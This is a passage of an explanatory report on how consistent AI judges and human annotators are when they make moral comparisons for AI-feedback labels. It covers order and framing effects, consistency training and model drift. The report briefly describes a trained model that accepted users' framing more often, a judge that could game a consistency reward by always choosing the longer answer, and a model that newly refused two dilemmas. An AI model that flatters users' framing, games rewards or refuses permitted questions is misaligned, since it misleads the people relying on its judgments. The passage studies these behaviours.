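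Training raised agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the last stage, which rewards consistency, agreement reached 74.5%, so that stage seems to have helped, but most of the gain came from the rest of the training. Consistency between separate scores and direct comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still contradicted each other on about a third of the items. The researchers tested general answers and images, not moral dilemmas.

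*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method by Whitehouse and colleagues, which rewards a judge for giving the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders of the two answers. If correctness were not required, a judge could earn the full reward by always choosing the longer answer. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts more reliably than any other judge but had the third-lowest agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

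Moral comparisons rarely come with an answer key, so a developer can't simply copy these methods.

### Does more consistency mean better moral judgment?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this most directly, using a Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion effective parameters. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no act could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared all 28 pairs in each set of eight in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order. Training rewarded the arguments that won.

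The model was its own judge, so training changed both the judge and the model being judged. The researchers tested it on moral questions and arguments it had not been trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dilemmas: answer changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Everyday advice: indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Everyday disputes: sided with the narrator in both tellings | 45.3% | 44.0% |
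| Everyday advice: accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables: chose the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Judging arguments: order flips | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Judging arguments: pairs left unresolved, by a flip or a tie | 33.5% | 47.3% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but no better at resisting a one-sided account. Rescoring the same advice with a larger model also showed that acceptance of the user's framing had risen by 4.3 percentage points.

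Decisiveness alone could explain the drop in order flips, because a model that takes stronger stances will flip less even if its position bias stays the same. Training rewarded a decisive style. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common in the model's arguments, and the judge favoured them more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured.

A simpler experiment supports this explanation. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. Even arbitrarily chosen examples reduced flips on ambiguous dilemmas to 4.3%, a lower rate than training produced. However, the model sided with both narrators 48.8% of the time, slightly more often than before.

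Examples chosen to discourage this behaviour reduced it to 26.8% and flips to 2.1%. But the model then accepted the user's framing more often, in 29.0% of cases, and called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

The results for judging arguments matter most for AI-feedback labels. After training, the model settled fewer pairs, leaving almost half unresolved, although it had become steadier when it answered dilemmas itself. A developer who checked only the dilemmas would have wrongly concluded that the model had become a more reliable judge. On the pairs it settled both before and after training, it agreed with people 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after.

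Size helped more than this training. Without the training, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters left only 10.7% of pairs unresolved. Its settled verdicts agreed with people's 80.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the small model without the training. The larger model therefore gave a settled verdict that matched people's on about 72% of all pairs, compared with about 52% for the small one. Greater consistency can be valuable even when the accuracy of settled verdicts barely changes.

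The experiment is a limited test of consistency training. It rewarded the model for good arguments, not directly for giving the same answer in both orders. Two variants of the training, one using invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels, also produced low flip rates without reducing the tendency to side with the narrator. But the researchers ran each version only once, on one small model. The results therefore don't show that a reward combining consistency with a good moral standard would fail.

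### What should the judge be consistent with?

One way to supply a standard is to choose a moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model to reason about dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. The utilitarian and deontological training carried over to new dilemmas, while the virtue ethics training worked less well. After utilitarian training, the model's scores for deontology and virtue ethics fell to 0.014 and 0.022, so it had almost stopped reasoning in those ways.

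Having a judge follow a single moral theory could reduce cycles that come from switching between principles. However, the study measured how well the model followed its assigned theory, not whether its verdicts were transitive or stayed the same when the order changed. Using one theory would also defeat the purpose of having several principles in a constitution. A judge that applied utilitarianism perfectly would still make mistakes if its designers wanted it to respect promises that a utilitarian would break.

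Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a cognitive bias always requires a choice about what should replace it. They give the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Removing a bias toward inaction doesn't make the car neutral, because somebody still has to decide when it should turn.

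The argument is convincing for omission bias and applies equally to cycles between moral principles, but it is much weaker for position bias. Nobody thinks an answer becomes morally better by appearing first, so a developer can train a judge to ignore the order without taking a side on any moral question. To train it out of a cycle between honesty, kindness and helpfulness, the developer would have to decide how much each should count.

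## Are a model's labels easier to repair than people's?

Averaging both orders, trying several wordings and measuring noise all require asking a judge about the same pair more than once, without earlier answers affecting later ones. This is easy with a language model but slow, and sometimes impossible, with a person.

### Asking the same judge twice

Huang sent each of the 24 forms of the rating question in a new conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one rating to fit another. Any agreement between a model's ratings across the 24 forms had to come from something stable in the model.

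Huang also sent thousands of identical prompts a second time, between three days and four weeks later. The answer stayed the same 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna's changes almost entirely cancelled out, so its average stance moved by only 0.001.

But repeating a prompt removes only a small part of the inconsistency. In a typical configuration, about 90% of the variation in a model's ratings of a dilemma came from differences between the 24 forms of the question, and about 10% from noise. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), was an extreme case. On 69% of the forms, its rating never changed when Huang repeated the question, yet its ratings varied more between equivalent forms than those of any commercial model in the study.

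People remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to avoid looking inconsistent. Eight versions of the same question would also tire most annotators. The obvious solution is to wait between rounds. Rehren asked people about the same six sacrificial dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart, so measuring the noise in one set of human judgments took about two weeks.

Judgments about these dilemmas were about as stable as people's answers to two general moral questionnaires. Rehren had expected the judgments to be unusually unstable because the dilemmas are designed to be hard.

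Rehren also tested whether people changed their answers for good reasons. If they did, a change between the first and second rounds should usually last into the third, and people who are more willing to revise their beliefs should change their answers more often. Good reasons did not easily explain the changes. This helps a developer a little, because a change without a reason is closer to noise, and averaging reduces noise in people's labels as well as in models'.

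### Can expertise or reflection make people consistent?

Professional philosophers seem most likely to judge moral cases consistently. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared them with two other groups on familiar kinds of cases, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, saving the five means pushing a man into the boxcar's path.

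People who saw Push first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad. People who saw Switch first often approved of diverting the boxcar but still condemned pushing the man. The effect of order was about the same size in all three groups, and philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics were no less affected by it.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which could explain why diverting the boxcar is acceptable and pushing the man isn't. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reported that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46% did after seeing Push first. Among philosophers who saw two pairs of cases ordered to shift opinion in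 the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%.

If this happens to the people who write constitutions, the cases they discuss first could influence the principles they choose, and therefore every label based on those principles.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to reduce the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the man, so nobody has to touch him.

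The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first case rose from 49 to 98 seconds.

The table shows how many people gave both acts the same rating on a seven-point scale.

| People and cases | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
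|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

People told to reflect were less likely to rate the two acts equally (39%, compared with 54% of the others), but the order effect was about the same size in both groups. Philosophers were no less susceptible to it than other participants, and neither familiarity with the trolley problem nor a stable prior opinion about the problem reduced it. The effect looks larger among ethics specialists than among other philosophers, though chance could explain the difference.

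The study was large enough to detect a fairly small benefit from reflection or from training in philosophy, so it is good evidence that neither is an easy solution. It is much weaker evidence about long deliberation, because fifteen seconds is a short time to consider a case about killing someone, and participants had nobody to discuss it with.

### Warnings, both descriptions and training

None of the participants received an explicit warning about order effects. The nearest evidence concerns framing. Participants read about a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and chose between a programme that would certainly save some of them and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the researchers described the results as people saved, and 79% chose it when the researchers described the same results as deaths. Among other participants,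 the figures were 43% and 83%.

Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about framing effects of this kind, and they were no less susceptible. A warning just before answering might still work, since it differs from simply knowing about the bias. Schwitzgebel thought a warning might either weaken the order effect or strengthen it by making people keener to look consistent. Even if a warning made their answers more stable, those answers might be wrong.

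Each participant went on to a second disaster described in the opposite terms, and their answers were closer to an even split than those of people who saw that description first. This counts against one defence of the framing effect, that people reasonably read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If that were the whole explanation, a description should have had the same effect whether it came first or second.

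However, participants may have carried over their first answer. Their two answers would then agree more often, but the order of the descriptions would still influence both. A developer who showed annotators both versions of a question could therefore get more consistent labels without any improvement in judgment.

The evidence on training that Schwitzgebel and Cushman review is also discouraging. In one study, intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students. In another, a 40-hour course in formal logic didn't improve undergraduates' performance on a standard reasoning puzzle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback. But moral comparisons rarely have known correct answers to base feedback on, which is also a problem for consistency training in models.

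In the second experiment, order no longer affected whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect (59% with Switch first, 62% with Switch second). This doesn't show that the first result was wrong, because the conditions differed from the first experiment's and only 66 philosophers took part under the most similar ones. The effect of order on judgments about the cases is much better supported, because it appeared in both experiments.

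Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a philosophy news site, describes a later and larger study of five biases. By its weaker criterion, laypeople were biased in four of the scenarios and moral philosophers in three, so any benefit from expertise was small. The post concludes that one of the five, a tendency to judge one's own acts differently from other people's, probably doesn't exist. Earlier researchers had reported it in both philosophers and laypeople, but in opposite directions.

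### One judge or many annotators

Different leanings partly cancel across many annotators, whereas a single model brings the same leaning to the whole dataset. Suppose each annotator leans toward declining requests by a different amount. Let m be the average lean, s the standard deviation of individual leans around it, and n the number of annotators. The typical error of their average is then:

√(m² + s²/n)

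If m is 5 percentage points and s is 20, the typical error is about 21 points for one annotator and 5.4 points for a hundred. Adding annotators can't reduce the error below 5 points, because all annotators share that part.

The error that annotators share can be large. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, about 1,400 people rated Switch on a scale where 7 means extremely bad. The average rating was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second. Adding annotators would not have removed this effect if they had all seen the cases in the same order. Randomising the order would have balanced it out, as it does for a model's position bias.

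A panel of models could in theory do the same job as a pool of annotators, but the models' errors overlap. The estimate that nine judges supplied only about two independent votes suggests that adding more judges would help little. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes when r is about 0.44, and at that correlation a hundred judges would be worth only 2.3.

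Huang's data show a similar overlap in moral views. On average, one configuration's stances across the dilemmas accounted for 67% of the variation in another's, compared with 52% of the variation in people's choices. Only 19 of the 253 pairs compare the same model at different reasoning settings. Even if those 19 agreed perfectly, the average for the rest would still be 64%.

A developer can't treat agreement among such models as independent confirmation, though these figures don't prove that the models share mistakes. The models may agree because they are right, and the human figures came from a different kind of question, which probably lowered the match.

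Choosing judges that disagree is also risky. Gemini 3 Flash's stances were the most unusual in the study, accounting for only 20% of the variation in the other configurations' stances on average. It would add the most independent vote to a panel, but it matched people's choices less closely than any other configuration.

### Repairs that expire

A model can change even when its name doesn't. Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions in June and August 2026, with reasoning switched off. One measure of its order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes-no bias stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet. When Huang requested a small amount of reasoning, the model reasoned on 59% of runs in June and none in August.

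Anthropic says it doesn't change a model's trained parameters under an existing name. It does change the software around the model, including safety filters and the system that routes requests, and describes the resulting differences as minor. Huang couldn't identify which change reduced the order effect. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the main comparison covered only 11 groups of matched questions. Two larger comparisons found drops of 41% and 48%.

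Drift like this matters most when a developer estimates a bias once and then subtracts it from later labels. Suppose a judge's stance on a pair stays at 0.10 in favour of A, while its order effect shrinks from −0.18 to −0.09.

| | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A when A comes first | 0.46 | 0.505 |
| The same, after adding June's correction of 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| Average of both orders | 0.55 | 0.55 |

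Applying the correction estimated in June to August's labels makes them too favourable to A, whereas averaging both orders gives the right figure in both months. A developer who subtracts an estimated bias instead should rerun a fixed set of pairs before each new batch. Checking a single measure isn't enough, since Sonnet 4.6's yes-no bias did not reveal the change. Using an open-weight model avoids the problem if the developer also keeps the software that runs it unchanged.

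A correction may also work poorly on new questions. Huang measured Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on 20 dilemmas and used them to predict its biases on ten others before examining the answers. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones (−0.44 and −0.49 for the pull toward an answer word, −0.37 and −0.32 for position). But the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 and 0.39). Such a correction can therefore bring a dataset's average close to the right value while leaving many of its labels wrong.

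### Which faults are easier to repair?

Making labels agree is often easier than making them right, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' training experiment showed.

| Fault | Whose labels are easier to make agree? | Whose labels are easier to make right? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The model's | The model's, slightly |
| Wording | The model's | Neither |
| Self-preference | People's | People's, slightly |
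| Cycles | Neither | Neither, without a decision about priorities |

The model's advantage is clearest for order effects, because a developer can show it a pair in both orders, each in a fresh conversation. To shield human labels from earlier cases in the same way, the developer would need a new person for every comparison. Randomising the order for people is much cheaper and works well for the average of a large dataset, but it doesn't remove the noise from each label. Since order is morally irrelevant, removing its effect makes labels slightly better as well as more consistent.

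To reduce the effect of wording, a developer can give a model many versions of a question and average its answers. Giving different versions to different annotators produces a similar average, but each label then depends on both the person and the wording. Both methods require someone to decide first which versions are equivalent, and the philosophers' susceptibility to framing suggests that even experts may find this hard.

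Hiring human annotators avoids most self-preference, because they usually wrote neither of the two AI answers. A developer who uses a model instead has to find one from a family that wrote neither answer. Either kind of judge may still favour answers that share its moral views.

Methods that remove verdicts from a cycle use only the labels, so they work the same way whether a person or a model produced them. Finding the cause of a cycle is easier with a model, because a developer can quickly repeat the prompts, reverse each pair and ask about one principle at a time. But if the cause is a conflict between honesty and kindness, more queries won't resolve it. The designers, or whoever has authority over the constitution, must decide which principle comes first. Hiring human annotators doesn't avoid that decision, and they have no more right than the model to make it unless they have been given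 that authority.
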